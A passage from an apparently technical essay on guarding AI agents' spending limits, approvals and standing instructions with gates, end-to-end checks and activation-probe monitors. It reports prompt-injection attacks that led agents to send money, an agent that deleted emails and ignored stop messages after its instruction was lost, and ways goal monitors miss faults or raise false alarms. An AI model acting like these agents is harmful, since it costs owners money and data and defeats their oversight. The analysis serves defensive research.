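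*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind. In its banking example, the agent can obtain permission to send money only after checking the balance, and the payee must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. The permission is a signed token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A second program verifies the signature immediately before the call goes through. The signature also serves as a checksum, since a change to any signed bit makes it invalid. It doesn't protect the count of remaining calls, because that changes with use, so the count needs its own second copy. The example limits the number of payments but not their size, so a $500 limit would need another rule. AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, also relies on permissions signed by the user and requires ordinary deterministic code to check them, even where a model handles everything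 else.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when a record is lost. Without the record, "pay only if the owner has approved" leads to a refusal, while "pay unless the owner has objected" leads to a payment. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns written policies into gate rules, preferably using the first form for approvals. The gate also uses up each approval on the first attempt, so a retry needs a new one.

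### Storage and checking time

Suppose the agent's permissions take up one kilobyte and the model has 27 billion 16-bit weights, or 54 gigabytes. A second copy of the permissions and two checksums then add about one part in 50 million to the memory the model uses.

To estimate the added time, I assume that one model call takes 1.7 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this as the average gap between two tool calls for an agent running on GPT-4o, and the model spent most of it interpreting one result and preparing the next call. Suresh and Gao's tokens took about 0.15 milliseconds to issue and verify, or 0.009% of such a call. Yu and colleagues' gate took three microseconds per decision. The security checks in Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues' *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, took the longest, at 19.6 milliseconds, or a little over 1%. Comparing two short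 records would add almost nothing to any of these figures.

Protecting a permission adds so little overhead that the engineer can protect them all. The gate's own code is also critical, because one flipped bit in it might let every payment through, but the gate runs in microseconds, so it can easily run twice. Selective hardening here means protecting the gate and its data thoroughly, and protecting the model's weights and activations less.

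### Security gained and tasks lost

A gate also refuses some legitimate actions, and these refusals are a much bigger drawback than the computing time. The table shows how gates affect prompt-injection attacks and ordinary tasks. InjecAgent is a set of tests similar to AgentDojo.

| Study and test | Agent's model | Successful attacks without and with the gate | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
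|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Gao, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| Suresh and Gao, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | −7.2 points |
| Suresh and Gao, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | −3.9 points |
| Suresh and Gao, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | −2.0 points |
| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% and 0% | −8.3 points |

The figures for ordinary tasks are imprecise. Suresh and Gao ran each test once, and the banking result comes from 16 tasks, so the true change could be between a loss of 21 points and a gain of two. The loss can also be much larger. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one version of Yu and colleagues' rules let 15 of 105 attacks through, and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary work. A stricter version stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 14.3%. Strict rules reduce task completion most where the agent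 has to read messages and files to find out whom to contact or pay, because the rules treat those sources as untrusted.

A gate can improve the work of an agent that often breaks its operator's rules on its own. In a simulated airline help desk, 66.3% of the agent's attempted changes broke a rule that Yu and colleagues had encoded (36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation). With the gate, 2.6% of the changes that went through broke a rule. The share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, presumably because each refusal came with a reason and the agent could try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar rise for GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, with gates that read the current database before each change. Without them, 78% of a cheaper agent's failures had left the database wrong without any error message. Missing approvals are a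 common problem. The gate in *LEANGUARD* (2026) stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed.

None of these studies injected hardware faults. The gates would probably stop a $5,000 payment from a faulty model, as they do from an attacked one, because they check the payment regardless of what caused it. The argument for protecting the limit itself with copies and checksums is based on experience with ordinary software.

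### Errors that a correct limit does not stop

The agent can make a wrong payment even when the limit is intact. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the gate blocked every transfer to the attacker's account in the 183 runs in which the agent attempted one. But in 8 of 288 runs under the standard attack, the agent responded to the attacker's request by sending the money instead to someone the user had paid before, and the gate allowed it. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250, including $40,000 in four equal payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

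The owner's limit should apply to a running total, because a limit of $500 per payment would still allow four payments of $400. The gate has to update both copies of the total with each payment, and a missed update could let the agent overspend.

A stricter rule about payees can also block legitimate payments. In one of the banking tasks, the gate blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and the gate could not distinguish it from a forged one.

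Keeping two copies of a limit doesn't help if the owner types 5000 instead of 500, because both copies then hold 5000 with valid checksums. Signatures have the same weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that AP2's signatures protect the signed permission but not the product listings, tool results and messages that shaped it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) adds that AP2's limits work only if the developer fills them in, which one of its sample agents fails to do. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot make up for a wrongly trusted source. Reading the new limit back from memory and showing it to the owner on another device is a useful precaution, since the owner can then catch typing mistakes as well as errors in the settings page.

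A value can also change after the gate has checked it. If the gate approves $320 and the bit worth 4,096 then flips in the outgoing request, the bank receives an order for $4,416. As described, Suresh and Gao's token would not prevent this, because it specifies the type of action and the account but not the payee or the amount. The system could instead sign the complete request and verify it at the last step, or the bank could enforce its own limit.

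Outside events can cause the same problem more often than bit flips do. Lilienthal and Hong found that in 56 of 66 multi-step AgentDojo tasks, the agent read something and later acted as if it could not have changed. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work that found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents. A web page can change between the agent's plan and its action, and so might a supplier's price or bank details. Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap between the check and the action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds by combining them into one tool. That makes a badly timed change much less likely but still possible.

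### Instructions lost from the model's context

An instruction can be intact on disk but have no effect because it is no longer in the model's input. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete. Willison quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue the instruction was lost. The agent started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer.

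The case rests on Yue's account, and reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, describes the loss of the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. Yue also admitted not knowing the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue wondering whether an instruction to "be proactive" had remained somewhere in the agent's files.

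Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with an open model. The agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Chen tested seven models with nine rules, including a $100 spending limit. The models obeyed every rule when they had the full conversation, but broke them in 30% of trials after compaction. For the spending limit, the rate rose by 43 percentage points. In a sample of 81 trials with compaction, the agents broke the rule in 40% of cases where the summary omitted it and in none of the 18 where the summary included it.

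Summaries are especially likely to drop prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions to leave something alone, but 6.2% of those about what to build. They argue that an agent can recover the purpose of its work by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

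The classical remedy works well here. The software stores each standing instruction separately, restores it word for word after every compaction, and compares the text in the context with the stored copy. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. The instructions still have to be identified first. Wang and colleagues used a small model to extract them from the user's messages, which preserved 90% to 95% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. The owner can avoid the remaining loss by entering instructions directly as settings.

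A model may not follow the instruction even when it is in the context. When Wang and colleagues repeated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, possibly because a summary could describe the task as deleting emails, which contradicted the instruction. A gate that requires a stored approval for each deletion would have stopped all of these deletions, regardless of what was in the model's context. A similar gate would enforce "ask me before paying a new supplier", which a $500 limit does not. Instructions that no simple rule can express, such as "be patient with customers", depend on the context alone.

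### The end-to-end argument

Copies, checksums and signatures each protect one stage of the payment. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained why protecting the stages is not enough. Their example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. An error could arise on either disk, in either computer's memory, in the software or on the network. Strengthening every stage would require engineers to anticipate every threat. Instead, B can read the finished file back from its own disk, calculate a checksum and send it to A. If that checksum doesn't match the original's, the program copies the file again.

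This final check covers errors at any stage, including those that nobody anticipated. A network at MIT without such a check verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed that this made the network reliable, but the data had no protection inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

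Saltzer and colleagues conclude that lower-level checks cannot replace the final one but can be worthwhile because they reduce retries. For the agent, the final check compares the outgoing payment, including its payee, amount and invoice, with the owner's original order. If this check works, a fault in a weight, an activation or the key-value cache can't cause a payment above the limit, and nobody has to find out which parts of the model are critical to prevent one.

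The program can resend a damaged file, but the owner may never recover a wrong payment, so the main check on a payment has to come before the money leaves. Reading the bank's record afterwards is still useful for stopping further payments if something went wrong.

The second difference is the effect of damage to the reference itself. If the file's stored checksum changes, a good file fails the test and the program copies it again, which only wastes time. If the stored limit changes from 500 to 4,596, the final check approves payments it should refuse. The limit therefore needs its own protection, even when every payment is checked.

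### Harmful actions that look normal

One reply to the end-to-end argument is that some harmful actions cannot be recognised from the action alone. A checksum can verify that a copied file matches the original, but no equivalent check can verify that an action is what the owner wants. For example, a payment of $320 to a known supplier is correct if the invoice is genuine and unpaid, but wrong if the agent paid the same invoice yesterday or if a hidden instruction in an email prompted the payment. The bank receives the same request in all three cases.

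Recording more of the history as explicit state solves part of the problem. A list of paid invoices catches the duplicate, and a record of where each account number came from catches some of the forgeries. Yu and colleagues suggest tying every payment to a request for that specific payment. This would have stopped the transfers to known payees, but they have not tested it. In Suresh and Gao's system, the agent must declare a purpose for each call, such as paying a bill. This prevents it from using a permission for some other declared purpose, but the model makes the declaration, so a misled or faulty model can declare an acceptable purpose.

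An attack can also cause a harmful payment by misleading the person who approves it. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against Suresh and Gao's gate aimed for a misleading answer instead of a tool call, which a gate on tools does not check. If the agent wrongly tells the owner that an invoice is genuine, the owner may approve the payment. The approval record, payee and limit are then all in order, and the only error is the model's judgment of the invoice.

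## Monitoring a model's internal representation of its goals

A hidden instruction or a fault can lead an agent to treat a forged invoice as genuine while leaving the spending limit and the approval record intact. An engineer might therefore try to find the activations that represent the model's current goal and raise an alarm if they change without authorisation. This would treat the goal as a critical variable, like the train's speed limit. Whether this can work depends on what a "goal representation" is.

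### Three meanings of "goal representation"

In the simplest sense, a model's representation of its goal is the words in its context, such as "pay the supplier's invoice". These words are explicit state, so software can compare them with a stored copy, but it can't tell from them whether the model is following them.

A goal representation can also be a pattern of activations that predicts which objective the model will pursue. To find one, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations and test it on new examples. The probe should do better than one trained directly on the model's input, because otherwise it may be computing the answer itself. Prediction alone is weak evidence of a goal representation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting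 requires no planning.

In the most demanding sense, a representation of a goal is a pattern of activations that changes the model's objective when it is altered. To demonstrate this, researchers have to edit the activations and show that the model then pursues the new objective more often than it does after a random edit of the same size. A successful edit doesn't show that the goal is the model's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that an objective can come entirely from the prompt. The goal's origin matters for questions about agency but not for monitoring, since a fault can corrupt a goal from any source.

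### Goals and plans in game-playing networks

The best evidence comes from small networks that play games. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The researchers then tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them and headed for the corner in many of the others. It therefore had at least two goals, and the position of the cheese helped to predict which one it would pursue.

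About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers. The team found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When it was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The 40% is not a success rate, because the same move may be right for both positions. Raising one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the matching square in the maze.

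The edits gave only partial control over the network. The average probability, per step, of the network following the path to a chosen square was 0.647 when the team edited one channel, 0.695 when they edited all 11, and higher still when they moved the cheese itself. Other parts of the network must therefore track the cheese too. Subtracting the pattern associated with the cheese made the network less likely to seek it, but adding the pattern had no effect.

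Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, and both did far better than probes that received the board itself. To make the network choose a longer route than usual, the team then added the probes' learned vectors to its activations.

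| Layer edited | Player took the longer route: learned direction | Random direction | Box took the longer route: learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes, tested on 200 levels made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Results for the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the learned directions were clearly better overall. Part of the edit had to be repeated at every step.

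Both networks process the board as a grid, so each activation corresponds to a square. This makes goals and plans unusually easy to find. A language model has no such mapping from its activations to the things its goals are about.

### Character traits in language models

Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that correspond to character traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to build such a "persona vector" from the model's average activations under contrasting prompts. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 1) when the prompt asks for caution and (2, 1) when it asks for recklessness. The difference is (2, 0), so the score depends only on the first number. Activations of (3.5, 7) score 3.5, which is closer to the cautious average of 4 than to the reckless average of 2.

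In *Neural Transparency* (2025), these scores rose roughly linearly as the level of a trait requested in the system prompt increased from one to five. Adding the vector to the activations also changes behaviour. *PERSONA* (2026) tested both ends of five personality traits, and three AI judges from different companies all rated the trait as stronger when the researchers added more of the vector.

This control has limits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a trade-off between the strength of the trait and the quality of the text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that adding two vectors together can also suppress one trait or weaken both. In that study, predictions from the vectors' geometry had a rank correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured results across 32 traits. The paper recommends testing the model's behaviour first and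 using the vectors as confirmation.

A trait is also different from a goal, since a cautious agent and a reckless one may both be trying to pay the same invoice. Monitoring a persona vector might detect a fault that makes an agent reckless, but probably not one that makes it pay the wrong supplier.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have had more success reading the activations of language-model agents than changing the agents' behaviour through them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map and asked it to reach a goal square. A nonlinear probe reconstructed up to 75.7% of the map's squares from the activations. Even on the largest maps, its best estimate of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average. A linear probe reconstructed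 only 39.1%, but this comparison may exaggerate the difference. The linear probe could only add the effect of the activations to the effect of a square's coordinates, so it had little scope to learn that different activations correspond to different goal locations.

The probes could also decode part of the agent's plan. A probe predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about its move, compared with 42% before. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The best probe predicted the next five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases, though guessing would succeed in only 0.1%.

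An agent that represents the goal's location correctly may not be heading there. In one version of the task, the map contained a useless key. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A probe that located the goal square correctly could have missed this distraction.

Changing the agent's actions was difficult. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a map where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the agent's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model on a map with a locked door. Before the model began to reason, their probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. However, the prompt stated whether the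 agent had the key, so the probe for the key was recovering explicit information.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to make the agent choose a particular move. Adding a direction associated with that move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8%. Editing the written reasoning was far more effective. A one-sentence claim that the agent's second choice was correct changed its preferred move in every case where it was less than 70% sure of the move it would eventually make, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% sure.

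The contrast is slightly less striking than it looks, because the probe at the edited location measured how settled the agent's choice was, while the edits were meant to change which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues also acknowledge that other edits might still work.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared reading and control more directly, using rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, about eight tokens in advance. When those activations were replaced with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of trials, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied on the rhyming word itself, even though the information was also present at the end of the line. An alarm based on the end-of-line activations would therefore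 have monitored a pattern that those two models hardly used.

### A linear probe as a monitor

To use a linear probe as a monitor, an operator multiplies each activation in a chosen layer by a learned weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total crosses a threshold. In the earlier example with two activations, the probe could flag any value of the first activation below 2.5 as too reckless.

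*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes TaskTracker, which comes closest to monitoring a goal. TaskTracker records a model's activations before and after the model reads outside data, such as an email, and uses a linear probe to check for changes that suggest the model has drifted from its task. The probe also worked on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. TaskTracker needs access to the activations, so a customer who uses a model through another company's service cannot run it.

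Monitoring with a probe adds very little computation or delay. For each token, a linear probe on one layer of GPT-OSS-20B needs 2,880 multiplications, less than a millionth of the number the model performs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that copying the activations out of a seven-billion-weight model caused no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. Google already uses probes in its Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job and used less than one ten-thousandth of the computation.

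A bigger problem is that probes can lose accuracy on new kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring part of the text instead of the average improved the results. Agents often work with very long contexts, so their monitors would face the same problem.

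*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports how well probes trained on one data set work on a related one. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Standard probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 63% on another. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples raised this to 75%, but did not help probes for harmful content, which stayed at about 78%.

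A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Gao monitored an agent just after it had read an attacker's hidden instructions, to predict whether it would carry them out. The best probe had an AUROC of 92%. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case and set the probe's threshold so that at most 5% of cases would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the probe missed all 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases because the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds.

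### How a goal differs from a critical variable

The train program can compare its speed limit with a reference copy that holds 70. A goal in a model's activations has no such copy, because the correct activations depend on everything in the context. Obtaining them requires running an undamaged model on the same input, which duplicates the computation. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) compares a damaged model's internal activations with those of a clean model to locate a fault. If an operator has a clean model, however, comparing the stored weights is simpler. TaskTracker uses the model's own earlier activations as its reference, but a weight that was already wrong would affect both the earlier and the later activations.

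The speed limit also changes rarely and through a known procedure, whereas an agent's goal changes with every task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents tried to maximise profit for 15 steps and then received a new goal of minimising emissions. A monitor that recognised only the first goal would flag agents that adopted the new goal and miss those that ignored it. The monitor therefore needs an explicit record, kept outside the model, of the currently authorised goal. Even within one task, an agent's intentions change often. The agent studied by Okcu and colleagues changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change would mostly flag ordinary deliberation.

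The limit is also stored in one place, but information about a goal is usually spread over many units. The maze network had at least 11 channels for the cheese, and the Sokoban network represented its plan in all three layers. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could predict whether a language model was about to use a tool from most of its layers and many positions in the text. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui could not change the rhyme by replacing the output of any single attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. Replacing the outputs of three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of trials. This spread gives a monitor many places to read the information, but it is much less helpful for selective hardening, because protecting one or two units leaves most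 of the representation exposed.

Other components may also take over after damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers but describes it as imperfect and noisy. Some of it may be a side effect of normalisation or of neurons that usually cancel part of the missing signal, according to research summarised in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). Whatever the cause, a monitor may raise an alarm about damage that later layers have made harmless. Fault injection may also make a component look unimportant because something else compensated for its loss.

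Finally, a correct goal doesn't guarantee a correct action. A monitor halfway through the model cannot detect a fault in a later layer, so the agent may intend to pay $70 and still write 198. Something similar can happen without a hardware fault. Okcu and colleagues give three examples in which the agent correctly answered that a wall blocked its path but still chose to walk into it. A gate that checks the outgoing payment covers the later steps that the monitor misses.

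### One million checks a day

Suppose an operator runs one million checks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, giving about 1,000 false alarms. If one real corruption occurs each day and the monitor catches it 90% of the time, there are on average 0.9 genuine alarms a day, or about one in every 1,100 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend 83 hours a day investigating them. One real corruption a day is also a high estimate. At the rate ByteDance measured, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has one silent corruption every eight days, and few of those would change an agent's goal.

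The false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a million for half of the alarms to be genuine. Confirming such a rate would take more than three million independent fault-free checks without a false alarm. Even confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such checks. One of Gao's four benchmarks had only 23 independent tasks for setting the threshold, too few to support a limit of even 10% on the false-alarm rate.

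The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long task. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks. At 0.1% per check, a task with 20 checks would have about a 2% chance of an unnecessary interruption.

Computers can do most of the investigation, however. After an alarm, the operator can process the same text again on a second machine with verified weights. A false alarm caused by the input should recur, but an alarm caused by a hardware fault on the first machine should not. Repeating 1,000 checks out of a million adds only about 0.1% to the total computation.

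This works only if probes give consistent results on healthy machines, which can round numbers slightly differently. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes while changing the number format and the number of requests processed together. When the text was identical, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. At that rate, about one of the 1,000 false alarms would look like a hardware fault. The real number would probably be higher, because many false alarms are likely to be close to the threshold, where small differences are most likely to change the verdict. The second machine must also process the text the first one wrote instead of generating its own. When rounding differences led the model to write different words, 12.9% of verdicts changed.

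Repeated alarms can also expose a persistent fault. If 100 servers share the million checks, each has about ten false alarms a day. A corrupted weight that triggered the monitor in 1% of checks would cause about 100 alarms a day on one server, which would be easy to notice. A fault that matters only in rare situations would be much harder to spot. The replayed fault that Rubey and colleagues found made their agent more likely to obey an attacker, raising the attacker's success rate by 12 percentage points. If one check in 1,000 involved an attack, that fault would add only about one alarm a day to the server's usual ten.

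### What a monitor could add against hardware faults

The arithmetic assumes that the monitor catches 90% of real corruptions, but no published study appears to have measured that rate for a goal monitor under random hardware faults. Rubey and colleagues injected such faults into agents but recorded only the agents' behaviour. Khatri's is the closest test of monitoring, but it covered rounding differences, which are far smaller than the worst bit flips, and its probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, not goals.

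A large error could easily make a simple probe give a wrong reading. In the example with two activations, a low first number means recklessness. If a bit flip turns that number into 32,768, the agent appears extremely cautious and the monitor raises no alarm. A limit on unusually high values would catch this error, but it would work equally well without any knowledge of the model's goals.

A proper test would set the monitor's threshold in advance, inject faults at random throughout the model, and measure the share of harmful actions the monitor flags before the agent carries them out. It would also need to compare the monitor with checksums and limits on activation values, since these may catch the same faults more reliably.

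The best argument for a goal monitor is that it adds so little overhead that it could be worthwhile even if it caught only a few corruptions. For example, it might detect a damaged key-value cache that had disrupted the model's representation of its task. The operator would have to protect the probe's weights and threshold, but these are a few thousand numbers at most and easy to duplicate.

Checksums and a clean copy are a more direct remedy for persistent faults in the weights. Reloading the weights repairs the damage without anyone having to know whether it affected a goal, a fact or a rule of grammar. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports another method that doesn't involve locating a goal. The method detected up to 99% of single bit flips and slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%.

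Neither method would help with the forged invoice if the weights were intact and the model had treated the invoice as genuine. A goal monitor might, since TaskTracker was designed for that kind of problem. The main reason to install one is therefore to guard against attacks and misleading data, and catching hardware faults would be an added benefit.
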